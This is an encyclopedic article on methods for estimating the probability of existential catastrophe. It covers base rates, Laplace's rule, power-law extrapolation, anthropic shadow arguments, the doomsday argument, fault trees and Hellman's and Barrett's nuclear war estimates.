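# Methods for estimating the probability of existential catastrophe

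## What is being estimated, and the ways of estimating it

Since the early 2000s, researchers in a small field have tried to estimate how likely humanity is to die out, or to permanently lose its long-term prospects, within a stated period, usually a century. Philosophers, physicists, risk analysts and professional forecasters have given probabilities for single hazards, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact, and for all hazards combined. Nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

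Probability estimates serve different purposes, which require different degrees of accuracy. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish prediction, prioritisation and coordination. A government weighing the cost of a safeguard against its benefit needs a probability it can use in the calculation. A funder choosing between two hazards may only need to know which is more likely. Groups that want to work together need only an upper or lower bound that all of them accept, even an extreme one. Rowe and Beard warn that people can easily mistake a figure chosen to draw attention to a neglected problem for one suitable for allocating money.

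### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

Even the plain definition of extinction, that no humans remain, has two problems, according to Greaves (2023) in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. First, humanity will certainly end at some point, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the concern must be premature extinction. Second, if humans slowly evolved into another intelligent and sentient species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone without anything terrible having happened.

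Some people survive a permanent collapse. In one of Greaves's examples, a nuclear war or a pandemic reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. In another, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take control of the world permanently, and most people born afterwards live badly. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) similarly divides the possibilities into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

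An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe within a stated period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in a 2002 paper, according to the essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*.

The word "permanently" makes it harder to put a number on the probability of existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of falling. Strictly speaking, humanity has not yet lost anything permanently. Greaves would still count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, and so prefers to define one as the loss of "a large fraction" of the expected value of humanity's future (the average value over possible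 futures, weighted by their probabilities). Greaves deliberately leaves "a large fraction" vague, so that either 90% or 50% would qualify. Forecasting questions need a more precise threshold, which may be why the people who write them so often ask about extinction or a death count instead.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but definitions differ on the threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, of 10% of the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed somewhere between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1% to 5% of everyone alive, which exceeds the first threshold but falls well short of the second. Forecasting projects commonly ask how likely it is that 10% of humanity will die within five years.

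### The same beliefs, different numbers

The estimate depends heavily on the exact question, as an invented example shows. A forecaster thinks that, with governments behaving as they do now, there is a 0.1% chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If one happens, the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that civilisation collapses permanently and a further 2% chance that everyone dies. The 5% and the 2% are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened. Multiplying 0.1% by 2% gives a 0.002% annual chance of extinction by this route.

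Turning an annual probability into a century one takes one more step. If the annual probability is *p*, the chance of getting through a single year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the century is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^100

For *p* = 0.1%, this comes to 9.5%, close to the 10% that multiplying by a hundred would give. For *p* = 1%, it comes to 63.4%, while multiplying by a hundred would give 100%.

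| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will such a pandemic kill at least 10% of humanity within 100 years, under present policy? | 9.5% |
| The same, if new safeguards halve the annual chance? | 4.9% |
| The same, within 10 years, under present policy? | 1.0% |
| Will such a pandemic cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, under present policy? | 0.7% |
| Will such a pandemic cause human extinction within 100 years, under present policy? | 0.2% |

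The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row, yet the highest answer is almost fifty times the lowest. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a single extinction probability as informative only when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. Many published figures don't make these clear. One example is p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating the probability. Two people who quote different figures, such as 5% and 20%, may therefore not disagree.

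The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same every year. If the annual chance is 1% for a decade and 0.1% for the next ninety years, the chance of catastrophe over the century is about 17%. If *p* is uncertain, and someone thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be the true annual rate, they should average the two resulting century-long probabilities, which gives 36%. Averaging the annual rates before converting gives 42%, which is too high.

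### Probability as frequency and as belief

There are two common accounts of what a probability is. On the frequentist account it is a long-run frequency: if a river has flooded ten times in a thousand years, the chance of a flood in any one year is about 1%. On the Bayesian account it is a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. Suppose an analyst thinks it 10% likely that a certain state has a secret bioweapons programme. A satellite photograph then shows a building of a kind that would be there 80% of the time if the programme existed and 20% of the time if it did not. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

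(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". He had no series of such crises from which to calculate a frequency, so the figure was a degree of belief. Greaves, who quotes it, thinks it might also describe an objective chance, just as a fair coin has a one-half chance of heads even if physics fixes in advance how it will land. Nearly everyone who works on existential risk accepts degrees of belief, according to Rowe and Beard, while some people in public health still prefer frequencies. Whether a degree of belief about a unique event means anything is a separate dispute.

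A degree of belief can also be a range. Rowe and Beard cite a study that put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence. If the annual probability stayed constant for a century, the range over that century would be 0.1% to 99.9%. Rowe and Beard argue that a risk deserves far more attention if the evidence cannot rule out 7% a year than if the risk is known to be small. Policymakers, however, may take so wide a range as a sign that nobody knows anything and that they can ignore the risk.

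Ordinary forecasts can be checked by their calibration and their Brier scores. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast of rain scores 0.01 on a dry day and 0.81 on a wet one. Neither check helps much with forecasts of extinction. If humanity survives the century, a forecaster who said 1% will score 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% will score 0.000001, and no one will be able to tell from those scores who understood the danger better.

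### Ten methods and their ratings

Researchers cannot use outcomes to tell which estimates are good, so some have evaluated the methods instead. In 2013, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared seven methods, ranging from asking a person for a number to computing large sets of possible worlds. One of the less familiar methods is evidential reasoning, in which the assessor states how much each piece of evidence supports survival and how much it supports extinction, and may leave the rest unassigned. For example, an assessor might judge that evidence of human adaptability gives 30% support to humanity surviving the next 1,000 years and 10% to its not surviving, with 60% unassigned. Tonn and Stiefel recommended using the methods together and showing all the results to a panel of experts before asking for its overall judgement.

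The broader review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024; first published in 2020), collects 67 quantified claims across 13 kinds of hazard. It includes claims about extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe commonly associated with either, so the 67 figures do not all describe the same event. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), part of a later exchange with the risk analyst Seth Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox add that a term like "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement. They also generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing each risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. They suspect that this overstates future risk, because it leaves out new technology and better governance.

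Beard and colleagues' ten methods fall into a few families. Analytical approaches use no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument. One version assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the whole span of human history. There is then a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last 2.5% of that span, in which case humanity's future is at most one thirty-ninth as long as its past. Taking the past as 200,000 years, the astrophysicist Richard Gott calculated a 2.5% chance that humanity will last less than another 5,100 years. Fergus Simpson, using a different version, got a 20% chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues rate the approach Very Low on everything except ease of use, but they allow that it can supply a prior for Bayesian estimates, where the choice of prior strongly affects the result if evidence is scarce.

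Four of the methods build models:

- Extrapolation and toy modelling take a rate from past events, or multiply a few probabilities along a chain.
- A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it.
- A Bayesian network does the same job but lets the failures depend on one another, at the price of needing a probability for every such dependence.
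- Other researchers adapt large existing models, such as those of the climate or of influenza, to look at extreme outcomes.

The other five rest on judgement. A single person may give an opinion, or a survey may average the opinions of many. Weighted aggregation gives more weight to the opinions of people with better track records. Enhanced solicitation is meant to improve the judgements themselves. In the Delphi technique, for instance, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and then answer again. In a prediction market, traders bet on the outcome and the price serves as the forecast.

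Beard and colleagues rated each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles and reports doubt. Accessibility is whether a small research group could carry it out, and utility is whether the result would help someone set policy or explain a risk. The table below gives the ratings from *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, with the most accessible methods first. An asterisk appears to mark a rating they held with less confidence.

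| Method | Accessibility | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical approaches | High | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Total risk |
| Extrapolation and toy modelling | High | Low | Low | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space, particle physics, asteroids |
| Individual opinion | High | Low/Medium | Very Low | Low | Total risk, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
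| Fault trees | Medium* | Medium | Low | Medium* | Nuclear war, AI |
| Opinion surveys | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low | AI, nuclear war, total risk |
| Prediction markets | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low | Total risk |
| Bayesian networks | Low | High/Medium | High | Medium* | None |
| Weighted aggregation | Low | Low/Medium | Low | Low | None |
| Enhanced solicitation | Low | High/Medium | Medium* | Medium* | Pandemics, nuclear war, total risk |
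| Adapting large-scale models | Very Low | High | High | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |

Every method scores Low or worse on at least one criterion. None of the three methods that anyone can use scores above Low/Medium for rigour, and the three strongest overall are all hard to carry out. One of those three, Bayesian networks, had produced no estimates of existential risk when the methods were reviewed. The ratings are informal opinions, and the reviewers did not fully agree about weighted aggregation. Nobody has shown that higher-rated methods give more accurate estimates.

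Researchers mostly used whatever methods were readily available. Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% relied at least in part on the opinion of the author or others, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. That group included every source on AI, even the one that used a fault tree.

Some of the table is out of date. Beard and colleagues wrote that no superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, had tried to predict human extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a 2022 tournament that asked them to do so, alongside experts on each hazard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks language models to estimate the risk, a method the review does not list.

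Beard and colleagues disagree with Tonn and Stiefel about what to do with so many imperfect methods. They argue that showing every result to one panel would blend approaches that are valuable because they differ, and would give small research groups even more work. They recommend that researchers choose a method that suits their purpose and resources and apply it properly, which they found happens less often than it should. Few people who offered a personal probability had taken even the few hours of training that improve calibration, and many hid their doubts in vague wording around a precise figure, because admitting uncertainty can make an expert seem less credible. One widely cited estimate for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. In the most extreme case in the review, two groups applied the same toy model to the risk of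 a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza, and their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

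## Estimating from past events and near misses

Researchers who estimate a probability from history usually start with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found 18 recorded cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used, or may have used, biological weapons. Dividing by 85 years gives about a 20% chance per year. They then halved the figure because many of the cases fell in great-power wars, which are rare. This adjustment required a judgement about how closely the future will resemble the past. For an event that has never happened, the same division gives zero, which is useless as a forecast.

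### Events that have never happened

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. Under Laplace's rule, after *n* years without an event, the estimated chance of one in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). For nuclear war this is 1/83, or 1.2%. The rule follows from Bayes' rule if one starts by treating every annual probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each year without an event makes the higher probabilities less likely, and 1/(*n* + 2) is the average of all the probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is after *n* such years.

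The rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3/*n* on an event's annual probability *p* after *n* years without it. If *p* were higher than that, the chance of *n* such years in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, would be less than 5%. For 81 years the limit is 3.7%. The record is weak evidence of how far below the limit the true probability lies. The chance of 81 years without the event is 44% if the annual probability is 1% and 99% if it is 0.01%, so the evidence favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

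With so little evidence, the starting assumption affects the estimate. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives extra weight to probabilities near 0% and 100%. It produces an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1), or 0.6% a year, half of Laplace's figure. Changing the start date to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and became the second nuclear power, has much less effect, with Laplace's rule then giving 1.3%.

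Under Laplace's rule, the chance of *m* more years without nuclear war is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the next hundred years this is 82/182, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one nuclear war. Repeating the 1.2% for a hundred years would give 70%, which is too high because each further year without war should lower the estimate. Both calculations assume that the underlying danger was the same in 1962 as in 1995 and will not change. They also cover any nuclear war between nuclear powers, including one that ends after two explosions, so neither figure is an estimate of existential risk.

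### Extrapolating from smaller events

Where small disasters are common and large ones are rare, researchers can fit a curve to the small ones and extend it. The usual curve is a power law:

P(*X* > *x*) = (*x* / *x*_min)^(−*a*)

Here *X* is the number of deaths in an event, *x*_min is the smallest death toll to which the curve applies, and *a* is an exponent the analyst estimates from the data. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes events rarer by the same factor, whether from 10 deaths to 100 or from 100 million to a billion. The table shows how small changes in *a* affect the largest events, with *x*_min set at one death.

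| Exponent *a* | Share of events that kill more than 1,000 | Share that kill more than 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.3% | 1 in 7,600 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1 in 71,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 1 in 660,000 |

Raising a power law's tail exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the share of events that kill more than a thousand people, which would be hard to detect in a short record, but it cuts the share that kill more than five billion by a factor of nine.

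Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied this method to biological attacks. They took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier work on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, which gives each attack a 0.000014 probability of killing more than five billion people. They assumed one attack a year and guessed that one in ten attacks of that size would eventually lead to extinction. The result is an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million, or about 0.014% over a century. For biological warfare, they used an exponent of 0.41, estimated from wars between 1820 and 1997, and assumed a new war every two years. They attributed a tenth of the wars with more than five billion deaths to biological weapons and again assumed that a tenth of those would end in extinction. That gave an annual extinction risk of 5 in 10 million.

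The recorded attacks were far smaller than the catastrophes being estimated. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use one review that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and they killed five people. The rate of one attack a year includes hoaxes and attacks that hurt nobody, but the formula, as they apply it, describes attacks that kill at least one person. Counting only fatal attacks would lower the estimate. Advances in biotechnology could raise it by much more, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their historical models leave out this main source of future risk. They offer the results as rough orders of magnitude. For comparison, they cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median estimate of the probability of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%. That is more than a hundred times their own estimate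 for attacks over a century.

The shape of the curve is an assumption. Beard and colleagues note that one study of influenza deaths used an exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks much faster than a power law's. They also report a disagreement over the chance of another solar storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859. After comparing two statistical estimates, one researcher concluded only that such a storm was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

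### Near misses

A disaster that almost happened is also evidence. The risk analyst Gordon Woo argues for "counterfactual analysis", in which analysts consider how past events could have turned out differently and include those outcomes in the estimate. Beard and colleagues illustrate the point with asteroids of a size that has a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year. There is a 67% chance that a century of records would contain no strike, in which case an analyst who counted only strikes would underestimate the risk.

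Suppose, though, that astronomers had seen 40 such asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the Earth's centre during that century. A circle of that radius has a hundred times the area of the Earth's cross-section, so about one in a hundred of the asteroids that cross it should hit the Earth, ignoring gravity. Forty passes then imply 0.4 strikes a century, or 0.004 a year. In this invented case, an analyst can get the right answer from a record with no hits by using geometry to work out how near each miss was.

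Estimates based on nuclear close calls depend on judgements about which incidents to count and how likely each was to lead to war. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Counting ten such incidents since 1945, each with a 1% chance of having led to nuclear war, gives an annual probability of 0.12%, while counting thirty with a 10% chance each gives 3.7%.

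The absence of war after these incidents only weakly limits estimates of how likely each was to cause one. By the same 5% test as in the rule of three, ten incidents without war are hard to reconcile with a chance of war above 26% per incident, and thirty with a chance above 9.5%. Multiplied by the number of incidents a year, these limits come to 3.2% and 3.5% a year, close to the 3.7% limit from counting only the years without war. A longer list of incidents therefore does not by itself show that the danger was greater. Any information the near misses add depends on a separate judgement of how close each one came to war.

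People disagree about that judgement. If Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors would still have had to believe it and order a launch. One reader may conclude that several safeguards were working, and another that avoiding war depended on one man's doubts. Governments keep some incidents secret, so the list is too short. They also change their procedures after other incidents, which makes old incidents a poor guide to present danger. Some analysts split a crisis into stages and estimate each separately, as Martin Hellman did for a crisis like Cuba's, but they still have to assign a probability to every stage.

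### Catastrophes that would have left no observers

Nobody can find an event in their own planet's past that would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore makes the worst natural disasters look rarer than they are.

In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of twenty such Earths, ten would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of them. The other ten would have an eruption, and people would survive on one. Observers would therefore exist on eleven Earths, only one of which had an eruption in its past. The observed frequency is 1/11, or 9%, while the true probability is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of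 survival falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares among the hazards affected, to the extent that the estimates rely on traces found on Earth.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, makes a similar argument about disasters that would destroy the whole planet. Tegmark and Bostrom argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that such disasters are rare, since observers could only ever find that their own species had survived. They base their upper bound on the rate of these disasters on when habitable planets formed. If such disasters were frequent, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that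 formed early.

The main objection comes from Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, who argues that two effects cancel out. Among survivors, the observed frequency does tend to fall below the true probability. But long survival is itself evidence that the true probability is low. The algebra is short. If an eruption has probability *P* in each period and humanity survives each one with probability *Q*, then the chance of *k* eruptions in *n* periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to:

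*P*^*k* × (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *k*) × *Q*^*k*

The last term is the same for every value of *P*, so it cancels when one compares values of *P*. This leaves the ordinary formula for estimating the bias of a coin from *k* heads in *n* tosses. The more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* contains the same expression. A geological record of one eruption in eleven periods is 72 times more likely if *P* is 1/11 than if it is 1/2. The factor of 5.5 is a correct answer to the different question of how many eruptions survivors should expect to find if *P* is 1/2.

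The disagreement is about whether survival counts as evidence. Supporters of the anthropic shadow think the geological record is like the catch from a net with large holes, which provides no evidence about small fish. Thomas replies with an imaginary Martian who watches the Earth from safety and can see any catastrophe there. The Martian would learn from the Earth's long survival that fatal eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts should conclude the same, even though no human could have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, without first imagining that they do not know who or where they are. He expects some philosophers to reject this, but the cancellation itself is hard to fault once survival is part of the evidence. Some estimates can avoid the dispute. For example, astronomers now judge the asteroid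 hazard mainly by searching for the asteroids themselves.

### Gott's doomsday argument

Gott gives humanity a 2.5% chance of lasting less than another 5,100 years. He also gives a 2.5% chance that the present falls in the first 2.5% of humanity's span, in which case the future is at least 39 times as long as the past. If humanity is *N* years old, the 95% interval for its remaining time therefore runs from *N*/39 to 39*N*. For *N* = 200,000, that is about 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. Gott suggests that this may be the best estimate available, since there are no life tables for intelligent species.

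More generally, the argument gives a chance of *N*/(*N* + *m*) that something *N* years old will last at least *m* more years. This is almost exactly Laplace's rule. It again gives a 45% chance that the 81 years without nuclear war between nuclear powers will continue for another hundred. For humanity, it gives a 0.05% chance of extinction in the next hundred years.

Gott, in *Space Longevity*, tested the method on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. The 95% intervals for their remaining time in office were right in 94.55% of cases, with one case undecided. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains why such a test can succeed without supporting a prediction about any particular leader, or about humanity. The method must hold on average across a large group of things observed at random moments. But once the age of one of them is known, how much longer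 it will probably last depends on how long things of that kind tend to last. For example, the method gives a 90-year-old a 50% chance of living to 180, which life tables contradict. According to Caves, the method is right only if the chance of lasting beyond a given time is inversely proportional to that time, and people should use it only for things with no identifiable timescale.

Counting births instead of years gives a much shorter estimate of humanity's future. The News International's *When will humans go extinct?* (2026) reports a calculation that starts from 117 billion births so far. There is a 95% chance that these make up more than 5% of all births there will ever be, so the total should be below 2.34 trillion, which humanity would reach in about 17,100 years at current birth rates. The same calculation with years gives 3.8 million years. Fergus Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016),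 which also reasons from the number of people, puts the annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, consistent with Simpson's 20% for a century.

Statisticians still disagree about whether a person's place in the order of births is evidence at all. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive a factor of 1/*N*, where *N* is the total number of humans who will ever live. They call its effect on very large totals mild, but a total a thousand times larger is penalized a thousand times more. Radford Neal rejects the factor and would rule out only totals smaller than the number of people already born. One of his objections is that the last person alive could use the same reasoning to infer that few people had lived before. Brewer and colleagues accept that inference in principle, but reply that a real survivor would know so much about the past that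 the factor would hardly matter.

The same reply limits how useful the doomsday argument is to forecasters. Anyone who knows about nuclear arsenals or asteroid orbits has better evidence than humanity's age, so the argument can serve only as a prior (the probability one starts with before looking at that evidence), which is the only role Beard and colleagues allow it. It is unreliable even as a prior, because Gott's version and Simpson's give estimates for the next century that differ by a factor of several hundred.

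### Natural hazards and new technologies

All these methods work best when the record is long and the underlying rate is steady. Natural hazards come closest to meeting both conditions. Humanity has survived them for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three limits their combined extinction risk to about 0.0015% a year, or 0.15% a century. Thomas describes a related estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who compared how well different extinction rates fit those 200,000 years. A rate of 1 in 100 million a year fits a million times better than a rate of 1 in 14,000, so they treated 1 in 14,000 as an upper estimate.

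For nuclear war the record is 81 years long, and the corresponding limit is almost 2,500 times higher. Conditions have also changed during that time. In biology, for example, Beard and colleagues say that laboratories have become safer, but that air travel, megacities and factory farms may help a new disease to spread.

A technology that does not yet exist has no track record, so analysts must estimate its risk from a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take the base rate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried this for AI that surpasses humans in general ability. One class consisted of earlier inventions that had seemed threatening, none of which caused human extinction. Using the Jeffreys prior, he estimated a 0.61% to 6.33% chance that the next such invention would cause extinction, depending on how he grouped the inventions. Other classes included product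 defects and the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on new continents. Across different ways of combining and interpreting the classes, his starting probabilities for human extinction from such AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

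## Breaking a catastrophe into steps

An unprecedented catastrophe can begin with events that have happened before. Laboratory workers sometimes catch the viruses they study, and early-warning systems sometimes give false alarms of missile attacks. Analysts can count such events, estimate how often each would lead to something worse, and combine the probabilities in a decomposition model.

### Chains, fault trees and Bayesian networks

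The simplest decomposition is a chain of events that must all happen. For three events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If a laboratory has a 1% chance each year of infecting a worker, and an infection has a 10% chance of spreading outside, the annual chance of an outbreak is 0.1%. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes into account all the earlier steps.

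A fault tree also allows for alternative causes. At an "and" gate, every cause must occur, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities, as in a chain. At an "or" gate, any one cause is enough, so two independent causes with probabilities of 1% and 2% give a combined probability of 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

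Multiplying goes wrong when one overlooked fact affects several steps. Suppose a laboratory relies on antiviral drugs, quarantine and contact tracing to stop an infected worker from starting an outbreak, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, there is a 0.1% chance that all three fail. But all three work only if somebody notices the infection. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and the 10% failure rates apply only to the rest, the chance becomes:

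0.1 + (0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 10.1%

This is about a hundred times as high. In a Bayesian network, the analyst would draw "infection noticed" as a separate node with arrows to the three safeguards, and give each safeguard one failure probability for noticed infections and another for unnoticed ones. The number of probabilities needed for a safeguard doubles with each yes-or-no fact it depends on, so three facts require eight probabilities and ten require 1,024.

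### Hellman's Cuban crisis

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published what he believes was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He considered only one route to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba, to keep the work manageable. He explains the four steps of that route in a Stanford course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

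| Step | Hellman's input | Annual probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis | 3 times in 50 years | 6% |
| It leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of full-scale war over a century would be between 2% and 39%.

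The three possible triggers were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defence in eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis. The number of triggers doesn't affect the result, because it cancels out when the two inputs are multiplied. 3/50 × 1/3 is one crisis in fifty years, or 2% a year. If Hellman had found ten triggers, the inputs would have been 10/50 and 1/10, and the product would still have been 2%.

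The other two inputs are judgements. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war were between one in three and even supports the top of the range for nuclear use. Hellman gave less weight to the estimate of about 1% by Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Bundy did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. Soviet troops on the island also had battlefield nuclear weapons, a possibility to which Kennedy's advisers gave little thought. Using Bundy's 1% in the third step would make the final result 0.002% to 0.01% a year.

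Kennedy may also have been talking about full-scale war, in which case the fourth step should not lower the estimate. Hellman kept that step's probability at 10% to 50% to avoid seeming alarmist, which Beard and colleagues call cherry-picking. Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba, but this is correct only if his inputs are not too high.

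In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman merges the first two steps because fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He puts the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year, mostly by ruling out the alternatives. He rejects 10% a year as too high because it would have left only a 0.1% chance of getting through the 66 years of deterrence he counts. He rejects 0.1% a year as too low because it implies an average wait of about a thousand years before such a war. He would expect about fifteen crises like Cuba's in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. But one war in fifteen crises means a 7% chance of war per crisis, so anyone who agreed with Bundy would find even 0.1% a year too high.

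The rate can also change quickly. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the world before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to someone playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the world during the war to someone playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the risk rises from about 1% to about 17% a year.

### False alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to study wars that start when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. In the American system, operators first investigate any sign of a missile launch. If a second kind of sensor confirms it, they call a conference to assess the threat. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles arrive.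 Barrett and colleagues assume that the Russian system works roughly the same way.

An "or" gate near the top of the fault tree separates launches during calm periods from launches during crises. Below it, "and" gates require both a false alarm serious enough to reach the country's leaders and a decision to launch. During a crisis, a minor alarm that operators cannot explain in time may be enough. The tree also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a missile strike.

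Barrett and colleagues took the frequency of alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 minor alarms a year and either two serious alarms or none. They took the frequency of crises largely from Hellman, with 2% a year as the most likely value. For events with effectively no recorded cases, such as a leader deciding to launch, they started from the same assumption as Laplace's rule and updated on the few occasions when they could have happened. They then drew 10,000 random combinations of inputs from their ranges and calculated the annual probability of war for each.

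| Annual probability of inadvertent war | If leaders might launch at any time | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The lowest and highest figures in the table match the range of 0.001% to 7% that Rowe and Beard cite. The top of that range is almost twice the 3.7% annual limit that the rule of three gives for nuclear war from any cause.

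The results were most sensitive to uncertainty about how long leaders have to decide, how many serious alarms occur and how likely leaders are to launch. Uncertainty about nuclear terrorism had little effect because ordinary false alarms are much more common. Some of the model's behaviour comes from the statistics rather than the warning systems. For example, halving the rate of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half. With fewer past alarms, there are fewer recorded cases of officials dismissing one, so the formula gives a higher chance that they will take the next one seriously.

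The tree is probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating the total probability. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If both took their forces off alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5%. Barrett and colleagues put less weight on specific values than on ranges and trends. They think their starting assumptions make some inputs too high, but that the model may still underestimate the total because it leaves out many ways for the system to fail.

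### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work on influenza and two coronaviruses.

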